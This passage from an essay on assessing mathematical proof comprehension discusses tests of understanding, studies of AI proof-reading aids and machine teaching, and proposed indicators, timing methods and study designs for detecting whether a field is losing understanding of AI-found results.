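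Mejia-Ramos, Fuller and colleagues (2012), in *An assessment model for proof comprehension in undergraduate mathematics*, use this proof to show how teachers can test different kinds of understanding separately. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (2018) lists seven kinds from their model, and each suggests a question:

| Kind of understanding | A question about this proof |
|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | Which of 7, 9, 13 and 23 does the theorem cover? |
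| Justification of claims | What does the proof use the fact about products for? |
| Logical structure | Which assumption does the contradiction refute? |
| High-level ideas | Which of these two summaries is better? |
| General method | What should M be for primes that leave remainder 5 when divided by 6? |
| Application to examples | If 3, 7, 11 and 19 were the only such primes, how would the argument go? |
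| Modular structure | Which part could stand alone as a lemma? |

*Comprehending Structured Proofs* (Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2014) tested 98 students from leading American mathematics departments on four of these, without letting them look back at the proof. About 71% picked the better summary and 72% the better example. Only 45% could say what the fact about products was for, and 41% found the right M for the new theorem. (M is 6 times the product of all the primes except 5, plus 5.) Guessing would have raised the score on the summary question, since the only choices were two summaries and "I don't know".

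The wrong answer to the example question contained only true statements. With the primes 3, 7, 11 and 19, M is 5,855, or 5 × 1,171, and 1,171 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. A student who chose that answer had done the arithmetic correctly but missed that the proof assumes the list contains every such prime.

Asking readers whether they understand is much easier than testing them, but less reliable. Another 202 students in the same study read a calculus proof. About 74% said they understood it fully, and 55% correctly answered a question about how to transfer its method. So at least a quarter of the students who claimed full understanding got that question wrong.

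Fuller and colleagues tested whether it helps to present a proof in levels, with a summary first and the details later. For a calculus proof, this raised the share of students who recognized a good summary from 63% to 76%. For a proof about primes, it lowered the share who could follow an example from 91% to 63%. A single total score would have hidden these opposite effects on different skills.

In *Comparative Judgment and Proof*, Davies (2020) argues that early undergraduates' comprehension of proofs has only one dimension. Davies had judges compare students' written summaries two at a time, a method that needs no marking scheme. The argument could be right even if a change in presentation affects only some kinds of question, because strong students may still do better than weak ones on every kind.

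Some students can find the new M by copying the pattern of symbols. Mejia-Ramos and colleagues suggest giving them a bad choice of M and asking why the proof fails. Suppose the full list of primes were 3 and 7, and a student left 3 in the product. Then M would be 4 × 3 × 7 + 3 = 87, which is 3 × 29. The factor 3 is already on the list, so there is no contradiction. Other signs of understanding, according to the mathematicians they interviewed, are knowing where a proof stops being routine and knowing why the obvious approach fails.

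Developing a good test takes many readers. *Practical Online Assessment of Mathematical Proof* (2020) describes a process that begins with open-ended questions and interviews with 12 students, and recommends that teachers drop questions that work badly, but a new research proof may not have 12 readers. *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (2026) draws on the same model for assessing graduate students, who are probably the most advanced group anyone can test in large enough numbers.

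### A test of two AI reading aids

In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) used comprehension questions to compare two kinds of AI help. Their program uses language models to translate a written proof into Lean and link the two versions. A reader can choose a number, see each step worked out for that number, and click on a statement to see which earlier steps it depends on.

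Sixteen computer science students each spent 15 minutes studying two related theorems with this program, and another 15 minutes studying a different pair with written proofs and the chatbot Gemini. They then answered questions from memory. One of the theorems is that

n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1

is always a perfect square. The proof multiplies the outer factors to get p = n² + 3n and the inner ones to get p + 2. The whole expression is then p(p + 2) + 1, which is (p + 1)².

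One question was whether the theorem could be generalized. A student who had used the program for this theorem answered that the spacing between the factors can change if the added constant changes too. With a spacing of 2, for example, the constant is 16, and 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 16 is 121, or 11². A student who had used the chatbot kept the constant at 1, which gives 106, not a square. But both students had also studied a version with a spacing of 4, so the question partly tested their memory.

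Answers averaged 2.59 on a scale from 0 to 3 after students used the program and 1.67 after they used the chatbot. An instructor who didn't know which tool the students had used compared their descriptions of the proofs, and preferred those written after using the program in 77.5% of comparisons for one theorem and 90% for the other. The tool made no clear difference when students put scrambled steps back in order. They got about 93% of pairs of steps in the right order after using the program and 95% after using the chatbot.

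A second person checked some of the ratings. Agreement between the two raters, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance), was 0.82 for an answer's detail, 0.56 for the understanding it showed and 0.44 for its clarity. Kambhamettu and colleagues report no kappa for correctness, the basis of the 2.59 and 1.67.

The graders therefore agreed most about detail, which a student can supply without much understanding. The instructor explained one preference partly by saying that students must use mathematical notation. The program displays formulas at every step, so it may have taught students to write more of them.

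The program also made it easier to try examples. Students looked at an average of 10.8 examples with it but asked Gemini only 2.8 questions. The study is good evidence that the program helps students answer questions about a short proof soon after reading it, but it did not measure what they remembered later or whether they could solve new problems.

### Whether people do better after the machine has taught them

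In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three increasingly strict criteria for machine learning. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data, and the strong criterion if it can also express in symbols what it has learned. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also teach people well enough that they outperform others who studied only the data.

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) measured experimentally how comprehensible a definition is, using how accurately people answer questions after studying it briefly. For example, a reader learns that X is a p of Y if X is a q of some Z and Z is a q of Y, and that fathers and mothers are q's of their children. The reader is then asked whether John is a p of Harry, given that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother. The answer is yes, because p means "grandparent"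 and q means "parent".

Complexity and meaningless names like p both affected how well people understood the definitions. In another experiment, participants couldn't learn a relation from examples alone but could apply the definition a machine had learned. This was the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning, and it suggests that people can easily understand some concepts they would struggle to discover.

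Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, showed that machine teaching can also do harm. They defined its effect as

effect = average score after machine teaching − average score after self-study

If the taught group scores 70% and the self-study group 55%, the effect is +15 percentage points. A negative effect means people would have done better without the explanation.

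The experiment used a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Nine territories lie on three islands, and a player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The main comparison covered 58 people recruited online, all with middling scores on a first test. Everyone saw the correct moves, but only half also saw explanations, which were based on rules that a program had learned.

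| Winning position | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| One move from a win | No clear difference |
| Two moves from a win | Taught group did better |
| Three moves from a win | Taught group did worse |

The rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that gives you two threats and leaves your opponent with none. The strategy for three moves uses this rule as one part of a longer chain. Ai and colleagues explain the results with a "cognitive window". An explanation does harm if it is too complex to absorb, and it can help only if applying it takes less effort than working out the answer directly. The rule for winning in one move is to look for a winning move, which people would do anyway.

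The evidence for this window is limited. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. The researchers also used what participants wrote in this experiment to estimate how complex a strategy people could absorb, so the experiment doesn't test that limit independently. But a 265-page guide to a proof could plausibly have the same problem as the three-move strategy. Readers who absorb only part of it may do worse than if they had worked from the papers they already knew.

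Ai and colleagues also asked some participants to describe their strategies. Nobody described a three-move win well, although 57% of the moves they were describing were correct. People can use a strategy they can't explain, as some of the chess grandmasters did with AlphaZero's ideas. Michie's criterion tests only whether people can use a strategy, so researchers who want explanations also need comprehension tests.

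*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes applying the criterion to research. Its strongest test is whether scientists taught by an AI can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they couldn't before. For the Riemann proof, half of a group of number theorists might study an explanation of the upper bound on the prime sums while the other half spent the same time reading existing papers. Both halves would then work on a related problem without AI.

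### Labels for verified and understood results

A field can't run an experiment for every new theorem, so it also needs simpler records. Heidari and Mohseni call a finding verified if it has passed a check that its community accepts, such as replication or formal verification. A verified finding becomes an understood one when people in the community can also explain, defend and contest it. They propose four rules:

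- **Labelling.** Authors who report a result that AI found say whether any human can explain why it holds.
- **Dependence.** Authors who rely on a result that nobody understands say so.
- **Building understanding.** Funders pay for the work of explaining such results, and institutions give credit for it.
- **Priority.** Researchers first explain the results whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those that many others depend on, and those that affect which questions people pursue or what findings mean for them.

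These rules let people use a result before they understand it. Heidari and Mohseni suggest using the gap between verified and understood findings as one indicator of a field's dependence on AI, and they let each field decide how large a gap to accept. They prefer labels on results to rules about how researchers work, because colleagues can catch someone who falsely claims to understand a result but can't see whether that person consulted an AI first.

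The dependence rule can substantially lower the share of results that count as understood. Suppose a field has 200 verified results and somebody can explain 150 of them, or 75%. If 30 of those 150 explanations rely on a result that nobody can explain, only 120 results, or 60%, count as understood under the rule.

A yes-or-no label is too coarse for some proofs. By early December 2026, people could explain two of the three steps in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so an author could honestly answer either "yes" or "no". Labeling each main step would be more useful.

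### Five indicators for a field

Labels depend on what authors say about themselves, so a field also needs measurements that other people can check. The table combines ideas from Heidari and Mohseni and Tao with new proposals. Nobody has tested the new ones, which the last column marks as "proposed here".

| Indicator | How to measure it | Main weakness | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share explained unaided | Pick verified results at random and count those that somebody can explain in an expert-level talk without AI | One explainer counts as much as fifty | Heidari and Mohseni's gap and Tao's talk; random sampling proposed here |
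| Number of explainers | Count the people who can give that talk | Some may never come forward | Proposed here |
| Reuse of the method | Count new proofs that adapt the argument, ignoring those that only cite the theorem | AI may do the adapting | Proposed here |
| Entry into textbooks | Record whether a textbook explains the proof within, say, ten years | Slow | Tao's last stage; use as an indicator proposed here |
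| Performance without the tool | Repeat comparable tests without AI every few years | Expensive | Heidari and Mohseni's tests for students; comparison across a field proposed here |

Sampling makes the first indicator practical to measure. If a group picked 50 of OpenAI's 377 October results at random and found people who could explain 10 of them, it could estimate that people can explain 20% of the whole set, with a 95% range of roughly 10% to 30%. The sample needs to be random because famous results are the most likely to have an explanation.

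The number of people who can explain a result shows how fragile a field's understanding of it is. Suppose each of them has a 30% chance of leaving the field within ten years. The chance that they all leave is 0.3², or 9%, if there are two of them, and 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, if there are five. This assumes that people leave independently, which is false if they are all about the same age, as are those who can explain the classification of finite simple groups.

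Counting how often later papers reuse a proof's argument extends the "general method" question to a whole field. A theorem may be cited hundreds of times by authors who have never read its proof, so three papers that adapt the argument to new problems are better evidence of understanding. Counting textbooks requires similar care, since some state a theorem without explaining why it is true.

To find out whether mathematicians have lost ability since they started using AI, we should compare their current scores without it to their scores before they had it. Suppose they averaged 60 points on a test before AI, and now average 90 with it and 57 without it. Their score without AI has fallen from 60 to 57, a drop of 5%. The gap between 57 and 90 suggests that they have become very dependent on AI, but that gap would grow whenever the tool improved, even if the mathematicians stayed the same.

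### How long results wait for an explanation

A sixth indicator, also proposed here, could be how long it takes people to explain a proof after it is verified. Suppose a field verifies five results on the same day. People explain three of them after 1, 20 and 90 days, and the other two are still unexplained at day 120.

The simplest summary is the average for the finished results, (1 + 20 + 90)/3 = 37 days. That is misleading, because it leaves out the two results that have waited longest. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive, and they often use the Kaplan–Meier method. Each time somebody explains a result, the method multiplies the share still unexplained by the fraction of waiting results that remain:

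| Day | Waiting just before | Explained | Share still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 90 | 3 | 1 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |

The median is day 90, the first day on which this share is at or below 50%. It is more than twice the average of the finished results.

Counting would have given the same shares in this example, but the method becomes useful when results arrive at different times. Suppose a sixth result has been waiting for only 10 days when the study ends. It counts among the waiting results on day 1 and drops out after day 10, because nobody knows what happens to it after that. The shares become 83%, 62.5% and about 42%, and the median is still 90 days.

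Leaving out unexplained results can even make a loss look like an improvement. If mathematicians stopped working on hard proofs, they might explain only the two easiest of the next five results, after 1 and 20 days. The average time to explanation, counting only the explained results, would fall from 37 days to 10.5. But the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still unexplained would be 60% after 120 days, so the field wouldn't yet have reached a median time to explanation.

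The method assumes that results that drop out of the count are no harder than those that remain, so researchers must keep a proof on the list even when people give up on it. They also need a clear event to mark the end of the wait, such as the first expert-level talk by someone other than the author. Five results are far too few for a real study, because the final share of 40% has a standard error of about 22 percentage points.

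### A study that could show a loss

A single measurement can't show that a field has lost understanding, even with a good indicator. If people can explain 60% of a field's results, that may be more or less than they could before AI. If the share has fallen, something other than AI may have caused the drop. A convincing study would need a baseline from before the AI tools were in use, subfields for comparison, tests taken without AI, and a rule fixed in advance for what counts as a loss.

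Researchers can no longer collect a clean baseline in subfields that use AI heavily, but departments that have kept old qualifying examinations and their marked answers could set the same questions again. Elsewhere, researchers could still test people before the tools become useful. Subfields where AI provers do less well, perhaps because Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions, would be good comparisons.

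Heidari and Mohseni suggest testing doctoral students by having them defend a method orally, perform analyses live, and critique unfamiliar work. These tests would also suit this study. The examiners would have to be in the room, because Shen and Tamkin found that some people use AI even when told not to.

Suppose the average score in subfields that use AI heavily falls from 70 to 61, while in the comparison subfields it falls from 68 to 66. The first group loses 9 points and the second loses 2, so the estimated effect of AI is a loss of 7 points. Mathematicians in the comparison subfields probably use some AI too, so the true effect could be larger.

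Before seeing any scores, the researchers could publish a rule such as this one:

- It is a loss if the estimated effect is a drop of at least 5 points, its 95% range excludes zero, and a second round of tests gives the same result.
- There is no important loss if the 95% range excludes a drop of 5 points or more.
- Otherwise the question stays open.

Without such a rule, people can pick whichever indicator supports what they already expected, whether that was a loss or not. Researchers also need the third outcome, because a study that finds no clear loss may be too small to detect one.

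A study large enough to settle the question would be difficult to run. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. They need about 280 people per group in each round if they test different people each time, but about 57 per group are enough if they test the same people twice and the two scores have a correlation of 0.8.

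Testing only the same people would miss skills that newcomers never learn, so the researchers would also have to test each new generation of doctoral students. They would need several subfields of each kind, since one subfield may decline because its best teacher retired.

These tests can't detect understanding that people would otherwise have gained, but researchers could look for signs of this loss by comparing how many new methods people develop in each group of subfields.

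### What could make the results misleading

As a field proves more theorems, the share that people can explain may fall even while the number they can explain rises. If people can explain 80 of 100 results in one year and 200 of 400 a few years later, the share has dropped from 80% to 50%, but they can explain 120 more results. A study should report both the share and the number. It should also retest the original 80, because only a drop among those would show that the field has lost understanding it once had.

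A change in the mix of topics can also make understanding appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose people explain 90% of results in combinatorics and 30% in a more technical subject. If each subject supplies half the results, the overall share explained is 60%. If combinatorics later supplies a quarter, the overall share falls to 45%, even though people explain each subject as well as before. Researchers can avoid this mistake by comparing results within each subject or by giving the subjects the same weights every year.

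Another problem is that readers may repeat AI-written explanations without understanding them. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, taught people to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test. If there are eight possible locations, a test that splits them evenly always rules out four, while one that splits them one and seven usually rules out only one.

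Language models rated the AI-written explanations above the hand-written templates that had worked in earlier experiments. But learners who read the AI-written explanations did no better than people who taught themselves. Short explanations by experts helped learners who started stronger. The researchers call these results exploratory, but they are a reason not to use a model's rating of an explanation to measure what readers learn.

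A mathematician could likewise prepare a fluent talk from an AI-written guide. The audience can better test the speaker's understanding by asking questions the guide doesn't answer. For the proof about primes, they might ask what goes wrong if M includes the factor 3. For a research proof, they could remove a hypothesis and ask which step fails first, or give the speaker a version with a deliberate error to find. A speaker who has only memorized the guide should find these questions much harder than one who understands the argument.

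People will also try to raise an indicator directly once their careers depend on it (Goodhart's law). They could use AI to write textbooks that nobody reads, adapt a proof in trivial ways to raise its reuse count, or coach one colleague to give a talk on each result. Examiners can make this harder by choosing results at random and keeping their questions secret. They could also keep individual scores out of decisions about jobs and grants. That would remove most of the reason to cheat, but then doing well on the test would not earn anyone credit for having digested a proof.
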